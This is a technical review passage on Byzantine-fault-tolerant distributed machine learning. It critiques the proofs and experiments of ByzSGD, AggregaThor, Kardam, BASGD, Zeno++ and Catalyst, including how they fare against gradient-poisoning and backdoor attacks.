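Here d is the number of parameters, K the Lipschitz coefficient, h the number of honest workers, and s an upper limit on the average distance between an honest gradient and the true one.

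The guaranteed contraction is extremely slow. With five servers and a quorum of four, each of the four honest servers may receive values from any two or all three of the other honest servers. That gives four possibilities per server and 4⁴ = 256 patterns, so ρ is at most 1/256 and the guaranteed reduction is at most one part in 1,024 per exchange. The spread also shrinks only once 3dγK is below ρ/4. For a model with 1.75 million parameters and K = 1, this requires a learning rate below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Real servers may converge far faster, as in the example above, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for any run of practical length.

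The inequality also assumes that the servers take the median at every step, although they exchange parameters only every T steps. This looks fixable, because the drift over any fixed number of steps disappears as γ falls. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' safety limit for T, 1/(3γ₁K), where γ₁ is the initial learning rate, is less well supported, because its derivation attributes all disagreement between honest gradients to differences between models and leaves out sampling noise.

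### Where the assumptions strain the proof

The 2020 appendix proves contraction only for quorums of at most ⌊(n − f)/2⌋. Since the minimum quorum size is 2f + 2, this implies n ≥ 5f + 4, so tolerating one Byzantine server would take nine servers instead of five.

The restriction seems unnecessary. If the quorum is n − f, only half of it, counting the server's own value, needs to come from the side of the midpoint with more honest servers, which always has enough of them. In the five-server example, A and B could each receive the values of C and D, while C and D receive each other's and A's. Every new value then lies between 2 and 3.5, whatever the Byzantine server sends, so the gap at least halves. The error is therefore in the written proof, and the threshold of 3f + 2 can stand. The abstract of the 2022 journal version, also by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, keeps that threshold but calls the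 tolerance of one third "asymptotically optimal", whereas the 2020 abstract called it "optimal".

The assumption that every pattern of arrivals has a positive probability is harder to drop. Suppose A and B are in one data centre and hold 0, while C and D are in another and hold 1. Replies from the same data centre always arrive first. A's quorum then consists of its own 0, B's 0, a 1 from C or D, and a Byzantine value. If the Byzantine server sends each server's own value back to it, A and B stay at 0 and C and D stay at 1 after every exchange. El-Mhamdi and colleagues informally describe their assumption as meaning that no network partition lasts forever, but this network has no partition, because values cross between the data centres in every exchange.

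The most serious problem is the noise floor. The theorem assumes that at every honest server the true gradient is always at least as long as

9hs + C · dK²/ρ

for some constant C, and it concludes that the same gradient tends to zero. Both can't be true if the floor is positive. The proof does support a weaker statement, that the average update points downhill as long as the gradient is above the floor. Kardam's proof runs into a similar barrier.

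ByzSGD's floor is also high. With 19 workers and f = 4, the first term alone requires the true gradient to be 135 times as long as s, so MDA's mild noise condition is no longer an advantage in the asynchronous proof. The second term exists because the spread between servers falls only in proportion to the learning rate, so taking the median can move a server about as far as a gradient step does. For five servers and 1.75 million parameters, d/ρ is at least 448 million. The inequality above suggests that this term should also be proportional to the noise, in which case larger mini-batches would lower the whole floor, though not to zero.

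The separate proof for synchronous networks does not solve the problem. To show that the servers converge, it assumes that the gradient goes to zero, based on the general guarantees of SGD. But it had to establish that those guarantees still hold when there are Byzantine machines.

### Training without servers and with different data

Guerraoui and his co-authors later dropped the assumption about arrival patterns. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied a system with no servers, in which every node holds its own model and data. The data may differ between nodes, and the adversary may delay honest messages, though not indefinitely. Earlier serverless methods such as BRIDGE and ByRDiE assumed synchronous networks, identical data and strongly convex losses.

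Approximate agreement on whole vectors was impractical for this. Its usual definition requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The known method needs more than f(d + 2) nodes, which means more than 1.75 million nodes for one Byzantine node and 1.75 million parameters. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the convex hull requirement with a looser one they call averaging agreement. The honest nodes must be able to halve their spread as many times as they like, while their average moves by at most a constant C times the original spread.

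They prove that collaborative learning and averaging agreement are equivalent whenever the nodes' data differ. To train a model, the nodes run averaging agreement on their gradients and then on their models, to keep the models from drifting apart. If the true gradients of any two honest nodes differ by at most H, training can bring the gradient of the average loss down to about C · H. This bound has no noise floor because the nodes enlarge their mini-batches as training proceeds. The final mini-batch size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires mini-batches a hundred times larger.

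The equivalence also means that impossibility results for one problem apply to the other. No asynchronous algorithm can achieve a C below 2f/h, where h is now the number of honest nodes. With 19 nodes, C must be at least 0.375 if three are Byzantine and at least 0.92 if six are. An attacker can therefore keep training away from any flat point, however long the nodes train, at a distance that depends on how much the honest nodes' data differ.

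Two algorithms come close to these limits. The first uses minimum-diameter averaging and requires n ≥ 6f + 1, so 19 nodes tolerate three Byzantine ones. Its C is within a constant factor of the best possible when nearly all nodes are honest. The second requires only n ≥ 3f + 1, so 19 nodes tolerate six. It first uses reliable broadcast, which prevents a Byzantine node from sending different vectors to different nodes, and then averages each coordinate after discarding the extreme values. In tests with three ResNet image classifiers on identical data, the first algorithm slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7, while the second, with its extra messages, added slightly more than an order of magnitude of overhead.

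*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) considers a different target for the nodes, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Many agreement algorithms aim for a point in the safe area, a region that lies inside the honest convex hull whichever f vectors are Byzantine. The paper proves that this gives no bounded approximation of the geometric median. Nodes can agree on a vector inside the honest convex hull whose distance from the geometric median is arbitrarily large relative to the best achievable error.

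## What the experiments show: AggregaThor, ByzSGD and independent tests of Kardam

A robust aggregation rule protects a model only if every change to the model goes through it, and TensorFlow did not ensure this. It let any machine in a cluster run arbitrary operations on any other, so a single Byzantine worker could bypass the rule and write directly to the shared parameters. Damaskinos and colleagues point out in the AggregaThor paper that every worker in TensorFlow's own example of distributed training continually overwrote the parameters this way.

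AggregaThor fixes the vulnerability with a patch that makes the parameter server discard any operations other machines send it to run. It also lets only the server build the computation graph (TensorFlow's plan of which operations run where), so workers have no legitimate reason to send the server operations.

### Faster messages that may arrive damaged

Computers usually exchange data over TCP, a protocol that resends every lost packet and slows transmission when losses occur. UDP, the simpler alternative, sends each packet once. It is faster on a congested network, but gradients arrive with data missing. At a loss rate of 10%, practically every gradient is incomplete, because a gradient for 1.75 million parameters fills several thousand packets.

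Plain averaging cannot handle this damage, but a robust rule already tolerates up to f arbitrary gradients. AggregaThor can therefore replace the missing values with random numbers and treat the result like any other Byzantine gradient.

Damaskinos and colleagues tested this with 19 workers and f = 8, the most that Multi-Krum allows. Eight workers sent their gradients over UDP, and the network dropped an extra 10% of packets. AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow over TCP. Both took about ten times longer than they did without the extra packet loss.

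The eight unreliable links used up the whole allowance for Byzantine workers, so a real attacker on any other link would have exceeded it. It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on Byzantine resilience. Selective averaging, a simpler method that marks missing coordinates and averages those that arrive, did about as well as AggregaThor when there were no extra losses, but the comparison at 10% loss does not include it.

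### What AggregaThor costs

The main speed test used 19 workers, one trusted server and f = 4. The task was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and every worker was honest. Damaskinos and colleagues measured how long each system took to reach half of TensorFlow's final accuracy:

| System | Time | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow | 189 s | – |
| AggregaThor, plain averaging | about 202 s | 7% |
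| AggregaThor, Multi-Krum | about 225 s | 19% |
| AggregaThor, Bulyan | about 270 s | 43% |

Part of the slowdown comes from the framework itself. Compared with AggregaThor's own averaging, Multi-Krum costs about 11% and Bulyan about 34%.

Damaskinos and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to the time the server spends on aggregation, which was 27% of the running time for Multi-Krum and 52% for Bulyan. The Bulyan figure is hard to reconcile with a slowdown of only 43%, since a step that is half aggregation should take about twice as long as one with almost none. But aggregation plausibly does slow training, and if so, larger models should slow down less, because computing their gradients takes up more of each step. In a test with ResNet-50, a much larger network, both rules scaled better to many workers.

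Draco, an earlier system, has several workers compute the same gradients and compares the copies. It processed at most a tenth as many gradients per second as any of the TensorFlow-based systems.

Only two experiments involved misbehaving workers. In one, a single worker sent corrupted data, which made TensorFlow diverge but barely affected AggregaThor. The other was the test with lost packets. Neither included the attack that Bulyan was meant to stop, in which a gradient hides a large error in one coordinate. The experiments therefore measure Bulyan's overhead but not its benefit, and the case for using it rests on the theory.

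### ByzSGD under attack

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD with up to 20 workers and six servers, mostly on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. ByzSGD's final accuracy was around 5% lower. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to minimum-diameter averaging, which only brings training to a region around a good solution.

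Across five networks with between 80,000 and 63 million parameters, the reported throughput overhead was 24–176% for the synchronous version and 28–220% for the asynchronous one. Throughput can't fall by more than 100%, so these figures presumably mean extra time per update. If so, the asynchronous version makes between 31% and 78% as many updates per second as TensorFlow. The synchronous version was up to 70% faster than the asynchronous one, with the largest gains on large models, where sending fewer messages matters most.

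For Byzantine workers, they chose A Little Is Enough, an attack that Moran Baruch and co-authors published in 2019. The attackers estimate the average and spread of the honest gradients in each coordinate, then all send the average shifted by a small multiple of the spread. Each false gradient looks ordinary, but all of them pull a given coordinate in the same direction.

The attack had a clear effect once more than about a fifth of the workers were Byzantine. With eight Byzantine workers out of 20, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 67% without an attack. Only the synchronous version is supposed to tolerate eight, since the asynchronous one allows at most six. The result shows that keeping the number of Byzantine workers below the threshold is not enough to protect accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, because the honest gradients were noisier than minimum-diameter averaging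 allows. Larger mini-batches reduced the damage.

The tests with a Byzantine server were easier to pass. One server misbehaved in four ways:

- It sent its model multiplied by a negative number.
- It set a random 10% of the parameters to zero.
- It replaced the parameters with random numbers.
- It multiplied every parameter by 1.035.

Training reached high accuracy each time, but none of the four behaviours involved sending the honest servers conflicting models carefully chosen to keep the servers' own models apart. ByzSGD's median exchange has to withstand that attack.

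### Garfield, the successor

*Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) turned this line of work into a library for two widely used frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Its object-oriented design replaces the shared graph that AggregaThor had to patch. The library supports one server, several servers, or none, in which case the machines exchange results directly.

In the version they published the following year, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) report that tolerating Byzantine machines lowers accuracy, whereas tolerating crashes does not. They also found that tolerating Byzantine servers adds more overhead than tolerating Byzantine workers, and that communication reduces throughput more than robust aggregation does. The finding about communication fits ByzSGD, which sends many extra messages, better than AggregaThor, whose server spent up to half its time on aggregation. On its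 *Garfield* page, EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) lists its support for the library as retired.

### Kardam's own tests

Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam mainly for speed. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, using ten workers and f = 3. In most runs all ten workers were honest, and the gradients had a simulated staleness of about 12 updates.

Training diverged without dampening. Dampening by exp(−0.2τ) worked better than DynSGD's 1/(1 + τ), but exp(−0.5τ) dampened gradients too much, multiplying one with a staleness of τ = 12 by only 0.0025. With much longer delays, DynSGD's function did better than exp(−0.2τ).

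Without an attack, the filters dropped 27.9% of gradients when Kardam used DynSGD's function and 19.6% when it used exp(−0.2τ). Training needed no more updates than without the filters, but workers had to compute about 39% and 24% more gradients to produce the same number of updates. Under Damaskinos and colleagues' theorem, at most 70% of gradients can pass when n = 10 and f = 3. Here 72% and 80% passed, though they describe these figures as consistent with the theorem. The discrepancy does no harm in this case, but it confirms that the theorem does not describe the actual filter.

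Damaskinos and colleagues ran one attack, in which three of the ten workers sent their gradient multiplied by −10. Kardam filtered out every Byzantine gradient, but a filter that rejected everything would have done so too, and they do not report how many honest gradients Kardam rejected. They explain that nobody can test all possible attacks, so resilience has to come from a mathematical proof. Kardam's proofs do not settle whether it converges, so the independent tests matter more than this argument suggests.

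### Independent tests of Kardam

In *Zeno++*, Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with ten workers. They also found that Kardam caught every Byzantine gradient but rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. The model trained with Kardam learned less than one trained without the workers, on only the server's 2,500 validation images.

However, four or eight of the ten workers were Byzantine in these runs, and Kardam's proofs apply only when fewer than a third are. With four Byzantine workers, no setting of f can work. If f is 4, the frequency filter requires any nine consecutive accepted gradients to come from nine different workers. Only six workers are honest, so if the Lipschitz filter catches every Byzantine gradient, the server accepts one gradient from each honest worker and then no more. If f is smaller, Byzantine workers may supply most of the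 accepted gradients. The test therefore shows how badly Kardam fails with more Byzantine workers than its proofs allow, and leaves open whether it works when fewer than a third are Byzantine.

Xie and colleagues suggest instead that Kardam fails because it assumes a majority of honest gradients in any run of 2f + 1 that the server receives, while real attackers can easily send long runs of false ones. This misreads the method, because Kardam's guarantee concerns only the gradients the server accepts. The frequency filter enforces that guarantee by rejecting the rest, however many arrive.

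Their objection that the server must know who sent each gradient is stronger. Cryptographic signatures can stop one worker from impersonating another, but if the system accepts anonymous workers, one attacker can join many times.

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* contains a fairer test and a more damaging result. Yang and Li, who proposed the method in the title (BASGD for short), trained on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers. Three of them multiplied their gradients by −10, well within Kardam's range. Yang and Li then counted what Kardam rejected for three values of f:

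| Assumed f | Honest gradients rejected | Byzantine gradients rejected | Honest gradients rejected by the frequency filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 56.5% | 56.4% | 28.3% |
| 14 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 85.1% |

Kardam's filters rejected honest and Byzantine gradients equally often, so one in ten of the accepted gradients was still Byzantine, and ten times too long. For every 27 honest gradients pointing downhill, three Byzantine ones had the effect of 30 pointing uphill, so the average update made the model worse. Kardam did not converge in this test at any value of f that Yang and Li tried. On a language-modelling task, the same attack made it diverge.

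The last column shows the drawback of the frequency filter's strict rotation. At f = 14, which is beyond Kardam's limit for 30 workers, any 29 consecutive accepted gradients must come from 29 different workers, so the server rejects most of the gradients it receives. At f = 3, however, the Lipschitz filter accounted for most of the rejections, discarding 41% of honest gradients. Under Kardam's theorem, it should reject at most three in 27, or 11%.

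It is not clear why Kardam caught all the Byzantine gradients in the other two studies but only half in this one. Part of the reason may be that Yang and Li used mini-batches of 25 images, whereas Damaskinos and colleagues used 100 and Xie and colleagues 128. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which raise the Lipschitz filter's threshold, and once one Byzantine gradient gets through, honest ones can look like outliers.

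Kardam did better against milder attacks. When three workers added random noise to their gradients, it still converged, though with much lower accuracy. Against three workers using the A Little Is Enough attack, it performed about as well as BASGD on images.

Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, reached a similar verdict using 40 clients, ten of them faulty. They compared Kardam with BASGD and with Catalyst, their own method, measuring accuracy after a fixed time on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack again multiplied gradients by −10:

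| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kardam | 92.0% | 36.0% | 64.8% | 10.1% |
| BASGD | 66.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Catalyst | 89.4% | 92.0% | 64.6% | 68.7% |

Kardam was the best of the three when every client was honest but fell to chance level on CIFAR-10 under attack. The set-up put it at a disadvantage because the clients held different kinds of data, which violates one of Kardam's assumptions. Cox and colleagues also set its filtering parameter to 0.1, and if that is the assumed share of faulty clients, Kardam was configured for four when there were ten. The comparison also produced odd results, such as BASGD doing better on MNIST with an attack than without one.

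Kardam had one relative success, against a backdoor attack, in which faulty clients train the model to give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular mark. The backdoor worked 98.5% of the time on a model trained without a defence against Byzantine clients, 34.4% with BASGD, 12.7% with Kardam and 0.5% with Catalyst.

### What the alternatives require

Zeno++ checks each worker's gradient against one that the server computes on a small validation set, instead of comparing workers with one another. The server rescales the incoming gradient to the same length as its own and accepts it if the two point in sufficiently similar directions. This works even if most workers are Byzantine, and the server doesn't need to know which ones. But the server needs trustworthy data that resemble the workers' data, which may be impossible to get if the data stay with the workers for privacy. In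 the paper's tests, Zeno++ also rejected about half of the honest gradients, which is a substantial waste, though far fewer than Kardam rejected.

*SecureAFL* (2026) still uses Kardam, BASGD and Zeno++ as baselines. It also uses two newer methods, Sageflow and AFLGuard, which, like Zeno++, need a trusted dataset on the server.

BASGD needs no data on the server, but it doesn't update the model on every gradient. The server divides the workers among several buffers and averages the gradients in each. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server combines the averages with a robust rule such as the median. With 30 workers and ten buffers, three Byzantine workers can corrupt at most three averages. Workers never wait, because each receives the latest model as soon as it sends a gradient. If a buffer stays empty for too long, the server reassigns the active workers.

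More buffers give more protection but slow down the updates and lower accuracy when there is no attack. The designer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the number of Byzantine workers, and very slow workers count towards the same limit in BASGD's proof. In Yang and Li's tests, BASGD's momentum variant, in which workers send running averages of their gradients, added little running time. It took between 1,191 and 1,289 seconds to make 160 passes through the data, compared with 1,172 for ordinary asynchronous SGD and at least 1,522 for Kardam.

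Catalyst goes further back towards synchronous training. Before each update, the server waits for 2f + 1 clients to answer on the current model, groups their answers by direction and averages the largest group. With f = 10, the server needs 21 answers per update, and the fast clients sit idle until the last one arrives. Late answers still count, with a lower weight, if they agree with the group the server accepted for their version of the model.
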